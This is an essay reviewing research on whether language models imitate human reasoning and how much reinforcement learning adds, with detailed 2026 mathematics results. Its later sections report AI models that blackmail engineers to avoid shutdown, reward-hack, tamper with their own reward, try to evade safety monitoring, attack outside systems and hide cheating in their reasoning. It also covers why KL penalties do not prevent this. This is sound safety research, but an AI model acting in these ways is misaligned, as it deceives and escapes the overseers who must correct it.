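Copying human reasoning could mean using steps that many people share or thinking as a particular person does. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested whether models can think as a particular person does. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and used 100 of them in their main experiments. They gave a model a researcher's papers on earlier topics and asked it to reproduce the researcher's approach to a newer one, including the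 motivation, method and solution. Because the topic had changed, copying the researcher's phrases and favourite techniques wouldn't be enough.

Models came closer to the real paper when they had read the researcher's own earlier work than when they had read someone else's, so they had learned something specific to that researcher. But three senior PhD students judged 100 outputs from each model and found that GPT-5.1 had transferred the researcher's way of thinking in 2 per cent of cases, and the largest Qwen model tested in none. Most outputs imitated the earlier research or tried to go deeper and failed. Even when the models could read other papers by the researcher on the new topic, the success rates were only 4 and 1 per cent.

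Training two smaller models on many researchers at once made their wording closer to that of the real papers but lowered their scores for matching the researchers' assumptions and logic. Gu and colleagues think averaging many people erases what is distinctive about each, and that ordinary pretraining has the same problem.

The students' judgements agreed only moderately, and the other scores are hard to interpret. An AI grader gave GPT-5.1 an average of 4.16 out of 5 for sharing a researcher's basic assumptions when GPT-5.1 had read none of the researcher's papers. Llama 3.1, a smaller model, scored only 3.77 when given the researcher's actual reasoning. The scores may partly reflect the quality of the research writing.

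These results don't rule out the copying that Christiano described, because a model can learn useful steps from thousands of people without capturing how any one of them thinks. They are more discouraging for Cole Wyeth's plan to make AI safe by copying one trustworthy person, because a model that sounds like that person might approach an unfamiliar problem quite differently.

### People as pattern completers

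In his question, Christiano distinguishes predicting a person from reasoning as that person does. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people also decide by prediction. In its model, someone acts as if she had asked what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what a person like her does in a situation like this. She then does what she predicts such a person would do.

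For example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The most likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple, so she does. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation changes and she eats the banana. On this account, thinking step by step helps both people and language models because it breaks a large problem into small ones whose answers are easier to recognise.

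Steven Byrnes, by contrast, thinks that people act on such predictions only when something motivates them to. Leibo and colleagues think goals can come from pattern completion, as when someone who sees herself as a doctor thinks of curing the patient. They argue that their theory doesn't need a separate reward signal in the brain. If a text describes the aim of a game and the current position, then ends with a question about the player's next move, a powerful enough pattern completer will answer with the move most likely to achieve the aim.

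Much depends on what "powerful enough" means. To choose the best move instead of the one an ordinary player would make, the network must be able to find the best move and must predict from the text that it will come next.

As evidence, Leibo and colleagues cite patients who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. Researchers can get such a patient to act by showing the right hemisphere a reason, while showing a different reason to the left, which controls speech. When asked why they acted, patients confidently make up an explanation that fits what the left hemisphere saw. This resembles a language model completing a plausible story, but it is better evidence about how people explain their actions than about how they choose them. Leibo and colleagues also accept that reward-based theories can explain the same facts, and they prefer their own theory because they consider it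 simpler.

If they are right, human inventions show what pattern completion can achieve, which would weaken the argument that imitation is an inferior kind of thinking. Current language models still might not be able to do the same. In the theory, memories that are recalled often enough gradually change the predictive network, so people keep learning throughout life. Byrnes doubts that models in a sealed box could keep learning this way without new human data.

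### From good predictions to good actions

A system can predict better than people and still act no better than they do. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* imagined a future model trained on every human chess game but no computer games. It might understand Magnus Carlsen's play brilliantly, but the commenter expected the chess program Stockfish to beat it easily, because the model would have learned how people play. Another commenter replied that if the training text named the winner before listing the moves, a user could ask for a game that White wins and might get superhuman play. The first commenter thought the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

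Predictions can also mislead people who act on them. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and the records don't show how ill each patient was. A model could accurately predict that patients who receive the drug are more likely to die, even if the drug saves lives. A hospital that used this prediction to decide treatment might withhold the drug. Results from controlled experiments, like many of those in BrainBench, are safer to act on because the researchers decide who receives the treatment.

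A good predictor can improve decisions when something else supplies the options and a goal. For example, a laboratory might have to choose between two experiments, only one of which would succeed. If accuracy on BrainBench carried over to that choice, the average model would choose correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the neuroscientists.

Finding a rare success among many experiments is much harder. Suppose one design in 1,000 would work, and a model judges each design correctly 81 per cent of the time. It would wrongly approve about 190 designs that fail and have a 19 per cent chance of rejecting the one that works. The laboratory would still have to test the approved designs, and it would find no success if none of the proposed designs worked.

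## How much of today's ability comes from prediction and how much from reinforcement learning

In 2026, AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. These systems were first trained to predict human text, but their developers had also trained them with reinforcement learning. Their results show that a system that starts from human writing can go beyond what people have written. How strongly the results count against a human limit on prediction itself depends on how much of the ability came from prediction.

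### A hard proof, stage by stage

Steven Byrnes, who expects imitation to stop near the edge of human knowledge, credits it with nearly all the skill of current models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he puts its share at 99 per cent and gives post-training the other 1 per cent. To explain why, he imagines asking a model for a difficult proof and guesses its chance of success after each stage of training. Counting each doubling of that chance as one bit gives the following:

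| Stage completed | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added | Average attempts per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | 10⁵⁰ |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 | 3.3 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95 per cent. That is less than 99 per cent, but Byrnes uses the example only to argue that almost all the improvement comes from pretraining.

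Byrnes also argues that post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does. Training on feedback uses far less computation than pretraining, and developers often penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. Training with verifiable rewards uses more computation, but he thinks most of it goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the weights. He therefore thinks post-training favours some pretrained patterns over others rather than building new ones. He adds that this could change if developers scale up training with verifiable rewards enough.

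He repeated the claim in February 2026, in a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so studies of earlier models may not stay relevant for long.

### What the last eight bits are worth

Measuring ability in bits credits pretraining with much besides mathematics. A network that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁷ of writing a particular ten-token phrase, and about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰ of writing a particular 1,000-token proof. For the proof, pretraining's share of the bits would rise above 99.9 per cent. Much of that share would come from learning to spell, form sentences and use mathematical notation, so a model that wrote fluent but worthless proofs would already have most of the bits.

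The eight bits from post-training make the model in Byrnes's example usable for someone without a proof checker. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, that person would have to read about a thousand attempts to find a correct one, while at 30 per cent three or four would usually be enough. The difference matters less with a proof checker, because a program can generate a thousand attempts and discard the failures.

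The difference also grows with the length of the task. Suppose a project has ten steps, each as hard as this proof, and nobody can check the work until the end. The fully trained model would succeed about once in 170,000 attempts, and the pretrained model once in 10³⁰.

The contributions of prediction and reinforcement learning depend on each other. A network that succeeds once in 10⁵⁰ attempts would never earn a reward, so reinforcement learning could not improve it. Giving each stage a percentage of the credit hides this dependence, so researchers have looked for a more direct test of what reinforcement learning adds.

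### Giving the base model many attempts

One such test gives a base model many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance on the other 20. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves 4 per cent of the set on average and the trained model solves 60 per cent. With 28 attempts at each, the base model solves more problems on average than the trained model, and with 256 it will almost certainly solve all 80. In this example, reinforcement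 learning makes the model far more reliable but reduces the number of problems it can solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often raised a model's score on one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes solved more problems. They also found that training a model on the output of a stronger one did increase the number of problems it could solve. Byrnes cites the study in support of his view, although he wrote in 2025 that he wasn't sure how much to trust its numbers.

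A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and this weakens the measure when *k* is large. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23 per cent of the time.

To judge whether an ability was "already there" before reinforcement learning, it is more useful to compare what the models before and after training can do in a practical number of attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the argument that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's reasoning because it never introduces tokens outside the base model's existing distribution. But a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so the same argument would imply that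 pretraining added nothing either. Even Byrnes's untrained network already had one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing the proof.

### Drawing more out of a base model

If the base model already has the ability, a better sampling method might bring it out without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power and then rescales. Lowering the temperature does this to each token's probability separately, which can give a different result.

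Suppose a model starts with algebra 60 per cent of the time and then reaches one of ten different answers, each equally likely. The other 40 per cent of the time it starts with geometry, which always leads to the same answer. At a temperature of 0.25, the model starts with algebra 84 per cent of the time, because a low temperature favours the likelier start. Power sampling with a power of 4 chooses the geometry answer more than 99 per cent of the time, because that answer is much more probable than any one of the algebra answers. Comparing every possible answer would take too long, so power sampling repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and uses the probabilities to decide whether to keep each change.

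Karan and Du reported results close to those of reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Venhoff and colleagues (2025), using a different method, similarly found that reasoning models mainly learn when to check their work and when to go back and try another approach, both of which base models can already do.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared such explanations on 120 AIME problems, using a base model with four billion parameters and a version they had trained with verifiable rewards. Training raised the score on one attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, a gain of just under one bit. With 16 attempts, the trained model still scored higher, at 40 per cent compared with 30 for the base model.

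Power sampling improved the base model's score on MATH-500 from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, still well below the trained model's 84.4. On the harder AIME problems it gave no consistent improvement, and more answers got stuck in repetition or ended without a result. The researchers limited every answer to 8,192 tokens, and a longer limit might have helped.

The two models then wrote answers together. At each step, the program compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If they matched, it sampled from the base model, and if they differed, it used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but the score rose to 18.4 per cent, which recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from training.

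One of the borrowed tokens was always the opening word, "Alright". Starting the base model with that word and letting it write the rest raised its score to 13.2 per cent, but the later borrowed tokens mattered more. When the program used the base model's most probable token instead of the trained model's wherever the two differed, the score reached only 14.7 per cent.

This result gives both sides some support. The base model wrote 96 per cent of each answer, so it must already have been capable of most of the mathematics. But it didn't produce the decisive tokens by itself, and the program could identify which tokens to replace only by using a model trained with reinforcement learning. The replacements also changed the text that followed, nearly doubling the average length of the answers. Changing a few tokens, like making a small change to the weights, can therefore greatly affect what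 a model achieves.

When both had 256 attempts, the combined system also solved more problems (67.5 per cent) than the trained model (61.4 per cent). This fits the finding that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts less varied. Sampling mostly from the base model preserved some of the variety that training removes.

### When reinforcement learning adds something new

The usual reinforcement learning method makes it hard for a model to learn new abilities. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. If they all fail, there is nothing to strengthen. When a model's success rate on a problem is 0.1 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways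 of reasoning give the model no reward to learn from.

The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this obstacle. Practice on manageable problems can raise a model's success rate on harder ones until those also start to produce rewards. The paper's test for a real increase in ability is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model can't solve with the same large number of attempts.

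*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills that a model then combines. It also describes experiments in which training substantially improved pass@k on artificial tasks, such as combining given numbers to reach a target. Such tasks let researchers separate simple skills from combinations of them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a study cited in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion. Its subtitle states that language models learn new skills by composing old ones.

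A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If a problem takes 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it would solve the whole problem about once in 120 billion attempts. If training on short problems raised its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it would solve the long problem about once in 13 attempts. Training would have taught it no new kind of step, but it could now solve problems that it almost never solved before.

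The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to. The same improvement looks like more reliable old skills when the steps are examined and like a new ability when whole problems are. The survey's compromise is that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do.

These findings are harder to apply to the strongest models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues worked with models of three to eight billion parameters, and the leading laboratories can repeat the cycle on a much larger scale. The stages also overlap. OpenAI's training text for GPT-6 Astra included output from earlier models trained with reinforcement learning. If one model discovers a method by trial and error and the next learns it by predicting the first model's text, anyone comparing the second model with its own base version would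 wrongly credit the method to pretraining.

### New mathematics in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October it released hundreds more results, and *Quanta Magazine* reported that most of these came from a single prompt (cited in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

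On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero, and mathematicians use those points to estimate how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

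Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude had put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 per cent.

Mowshowitz also reproduces Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding setting for the full problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

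His one example starts from a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used to prove an easier version of the hypothesis. The method counts how many times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this count. Drawing on ideas from the easier version, Alpöge and Claude considered replacing the count with a chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one system of symmetries to another. Claude contributed the length of the chain, proposing √X links for a sum over the whole numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links.

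This proof came from an expert and a model working together over months, so it is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. An earlier result involved much less human mathematics. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a lower bound connected with the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself, and his messages were mostly ones such as "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work.

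On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace that contains only zero. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean version of the proof, and it passed three different proof checkers (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

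These results refute the claim that a system first trained on human text can only repeat what people already know. None of the human sources had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so voting among them or choosing the best one couldn't have produced a proof. The result could still be a very large combination of what different people know. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In March, Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians have only begun to study the proof, so they can't yet tell how much of it is new.

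The results are also hard to reconcile with a version of Byrnes's view that allows only small steps beyond human knowledge. He could still attribute the larger steps to reinforcement learning and, for the Riemann hypothesis, to Alpöge. He could also reply that no single theorem amounts to the centuries of independent progress he demands of the models in his sealed box.

The laboratories haven't disclosed enough about training to settle how much of their models' ability comes from prediction. Anthropic credits its August and December results to unreleased research versions of Claude, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use reinforcement learning in post-training. A direct test would give the base version of one of these models the same tools, proof checker and amount of computing power as the finished version. If the base version also found the proofs, prediction and selection would be enough to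 produce them. If it failed even with far more attempts, much of the finished version's ability would come from reinforcement learning.

### Beyond mathematics

After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that its methods should extend to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams, however, says the ability might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

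He imagines models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. He thinks AI research may be closer to mathematics because improving a model involves a similar kind of optimisation, but he adds that nobody knows.

How much reinforcement learning adds may depend on the quality of the feedback. A proof checker checks every attempt quickly and exactly, whereas an experiment in training an AI model costs money and can give a misleading result by chance. No program can reliably grade a wedding plan. If reinforcement learning supplied much of models' mathematical ability, they should be weaker in subjects where rewards are harder to provide. But such a weakness would be only modest evidence that it did, because a model trained purely on prediction would also benefit from using a proof checker while it worked.

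## Whether human intentions carry over and survive later training

The reinforcement learning that made models better at mathematics may also have changed the aims their behaviour serves. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe covers only pure imitators, so it doesn't settle whether this happened. How much later training can change a model depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

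### One network, many characters

To predict human writing well, a base model has to represent the aims of many people and characters. Marks and colleagues describe a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference.

In their view, post-training keeps these characters and determines which one answers the user. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and training on it moves the model towards the kind of character who would have given the answer in the example.

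Suppose a model starts with a 99 per cent probability that the Assistant is conscientious and a 1 per cent probability that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer leaves a security flaw in 1 per cent of programs, and a malicious one does so in 50 per cent. One training example of flawed code raises the probability of malice to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would have supplied it and the probability of malice would have stayed at 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on flawed code don't start misbehaving elsewhere if the training requests explicitly ask for the flaws.

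Other evidence comes from what models write about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Its post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the idea probably came from the pretraining text.

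Marks and colleagues don't know how complete this account is. In one experiment, a user's message proposed a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's turns.

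A system could also serve a goal that none of its characters has. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping people talking, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. Each character would behave like a person, but the switching would serve a goal that came from the reward.

### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

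Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. For example, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

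Reinforcement learning can also cause misbehaviour well beyond the subject of the training. Wang and colleagues found this when they rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training strengthened a representation of a badly behaved character that the model already had. The model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

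The researchers looked for that character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the misaligned ones. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

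*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to documents in a sample of one million from the web. These documents often described villains, domination and harmful agents. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The models' malice therefore seems to have human sources, even though no one wanted the models to be malicious.

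Other explanations are possible. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow training that erodes the internal structures behind a model's good behaviour. Erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment when they trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. To test this, it proposes repeating the training while preserving the answers the base model gives to questionnaires in many different roles. If the Assistant still became malicious, a change of character would be enough to explain it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that Marks and colleagues' account doesn't predict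 how coherent the new character will be.

The change is also easy to reverse. Training on about 200 good examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mistakes people had made, instead of model-generated ones, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

### Stories about AI in the training text

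If a model learns characters from text, what people write about AI could affect how an AI assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed most discussion of AI from the training text of one version. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations.

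They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

| Training text about AI | Bad choices in scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
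| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would make the bad choice half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect random choice more than a learned tendency to misbehave. The fall to 9 per cent is a much clearer effect, and it carried over to scenarios that the added documents didn't cover.

Most of the effect survived post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, while the one trained with good examples stayed at 9 per cent. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for post-training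 to target. These results come from a small model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a larger model does with real tools.

Anthropic found a similar effect in a stronger model. In fictional tests, some of its Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether rewards had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations rather than tasks where the model uses tools. In the unfamiliar situation, Claude relied on what it had learned from pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

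Training on stories about admirable AI systems, together with documents about Claude's constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, during which behaviour improved further.

The same researchers trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to act unethically in situations much like those in the tests. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. We would expect this if training shapes a character, because someone's reasons for acting well reveal more about their character than the action alone.

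### Byrnes's three stages

A model can behave well out of good motives or as part of a plan to gain trust, and Steven Byrnes thinks different stages of training affect the two very differently. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he divides a model's behaviour into three kinds. Sincere good behaviour stays good when the situation changes. Strategic good behaviour turns into betrayal when a good enough opportunity arises. The third kind is incoherent, grumpy or otherwise unhelpful.

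Pretraining produces far more sincere good behaviour than strategic good behaviour, because people who are kind in ordinary text are seldom preparing to betray someone. Training on human or AI feedback then removes most of the unhelpful behaviour. But sincere and strategic good behaviour look the same to a grader, so both become more common and the ratio between them doesn't change. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours whatever succeeds, including lying or cheating when they succeed.

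Suppose a base model's behaviour is 57 per cent sincere, 3 per cent strategic and 40 per cent unhelpful. Feedback that removed all the unhelpful behaviour would leave 95 per cent sincere and 5 per cent strategic, keeping the ratio at 19 to 1. If each later round of training for success doubled the odds of strategic behaviour, it would make up 63 per cent after five rounds.

Byrnes expects training for success to favour callousness because knowing what people want is different from caring about it. Someone with no social instincts who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream, but doesn't learn to want what Ahmed wants or to mind whether he gets it. In Byrnes's view, a system that learns its goals from rewards would likewise use its knowledge of people as a means to its own ends. In language models, imitation counteracts this, but less so as training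 for success increases.

He thought that the models of 2025 mostly weren't secretly plotting, and that developers could reduce the damage by fixing tasks that reward cheating, though he didn't know whether they could eliminate it. His evidence for the last stage was thin and consisted partly of reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more.

The argument is persuasive for training on feedback, since a grader who sees only answers can't reward the motive behind them. For the last stage of training, its strength depends more on the tasks, since a model gains nothing by cheating if a reliable proof checker grades its work. The best test is therefore to train a model on tasks where cheating works.

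### Models that learned to cheat

A model is reward hacking when it earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that Anthropic knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. They wanted to see what might have happened if the company had made little effort to prevent cheating.

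The model learned to cheat on the tasks. In simulated security tests, it also attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. Anthropic later ran a simplified version of one of these simulations on eight of its ordinary models and a model trained to cheat. Only the model trained to cheat carried out the attack, in 38 per cent of its runs.

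These results support Byrnes's claim that rewarding success by any means can produce a ruthless model, but they fit his account of strategic behaviour less well. The model's reasoning was strongly directed at satisfying the grader or getting a high score on the current task, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or gain reward later. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

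The pattern extends beyond models that researchers deliberately trained to cheat. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models saved during training explicitly reason about what their grader will reward. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, current models of this kind probably seek high scores for their own sake. That is less alarming than a hidden long-term plan, but such a model might behave well in training only because good behaviour is rewarded, so its behaviour is uncertain when nobody is grading.

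Smaller experiments have had more mixed results. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated a 2025 Anthropic study using models with public weights, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The programming tasks had loopholes, such as a way to end the program before the tests could fail it. In one set of runs, the researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and told the models not to use them, but the models still learned to use them.

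Learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, but how much varies with the model and the training. In these runs, the most misaligned models behaved badly in about 4 to 6 per cent of cases on average across the tests. In another set of runs, the models learned about the loopholes from invented documents. One of them framed a colleague in 65 per cent of cases but gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions only 2.5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to the broad malice that bad advice caused.

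### A penalty for straying from the imitator

When developers penalise a model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour, training maximises:

average reward − β × divergence of the trained model from the imitator

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of this training, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to:

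imitator's probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

For instance, a model of the speaker who says "yes" 70 per cent of the time might get a reward of 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". The best model would then say "no" 54 per cent of the time instead of 30 if β is 1, and 99.99 per cent of the time if β is 0.1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the imitator as a set of initial beliefs and the reward as evidence that updates them.

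With the penalty, no reward can raise the probability of an answer to which the imitator gives zero probability. The penalty would therefore be a strong safeguard if the imitator gave zero probability to everything a trustworthy person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) argues that a good imitator can't do this, because in an unfamiliar situation it doesn't know enough about the person to rule much out.

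Suppose a night guard would never switch off the security cameras, but an imitator trained on few examples of her near the controls assigns a one-in-a-million probability to her doing so. A model that always switched them off would diverge infinitely from the guard, but only by about 20 bits from the imitator. The penalty measures divergence from the imitator, so a large enough reward would outweigh it.

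Their theorem shows how small the penalty can be. It concerns an ideal imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior, which favours shorter programs. One program might describe how the guard usually behaves. Another might add that after the first power cut on a public holiday, she does whatever earns the most reward. If no such power cut has happened, both fit the data equally well.

If the extra instruction takes Δ bits to write, the longer program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one. A trained model can therefore behave normally until the power cut and then pursue reward indefinitely, with a total penalty of at most about Δ bits. Δ is small if the reward and the event are simple to describe.

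More data about the guard barely helps. The data would eventually include a power cut on a holiday, but other simple events would still not have happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. A copy of the model played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive a student's replies sounded. The researchers capped its total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher learned to say nothing, which led to many empty replies. Starting the silence used most of the permitted divergence, after which staying silent added almost none.

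Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep responding with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, yet the smaller allowance was enough to produce a good deal of silence. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original teacher over the one with the larger allowance 89 per cent of the time.

The experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the ideal imitator can't exist in practice and Mixtral was too weak to find the kind of strategy the theorem describes. Developers can also stop training when a model's behaviour gets worse.

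Golechha and colleagues found that their models still learned to cheat under most of the penalties they tried. With a stronger penalty, a model often cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. In this case the model misbehaved less on other tests, but its cheating was harder to detect from its reasoning.

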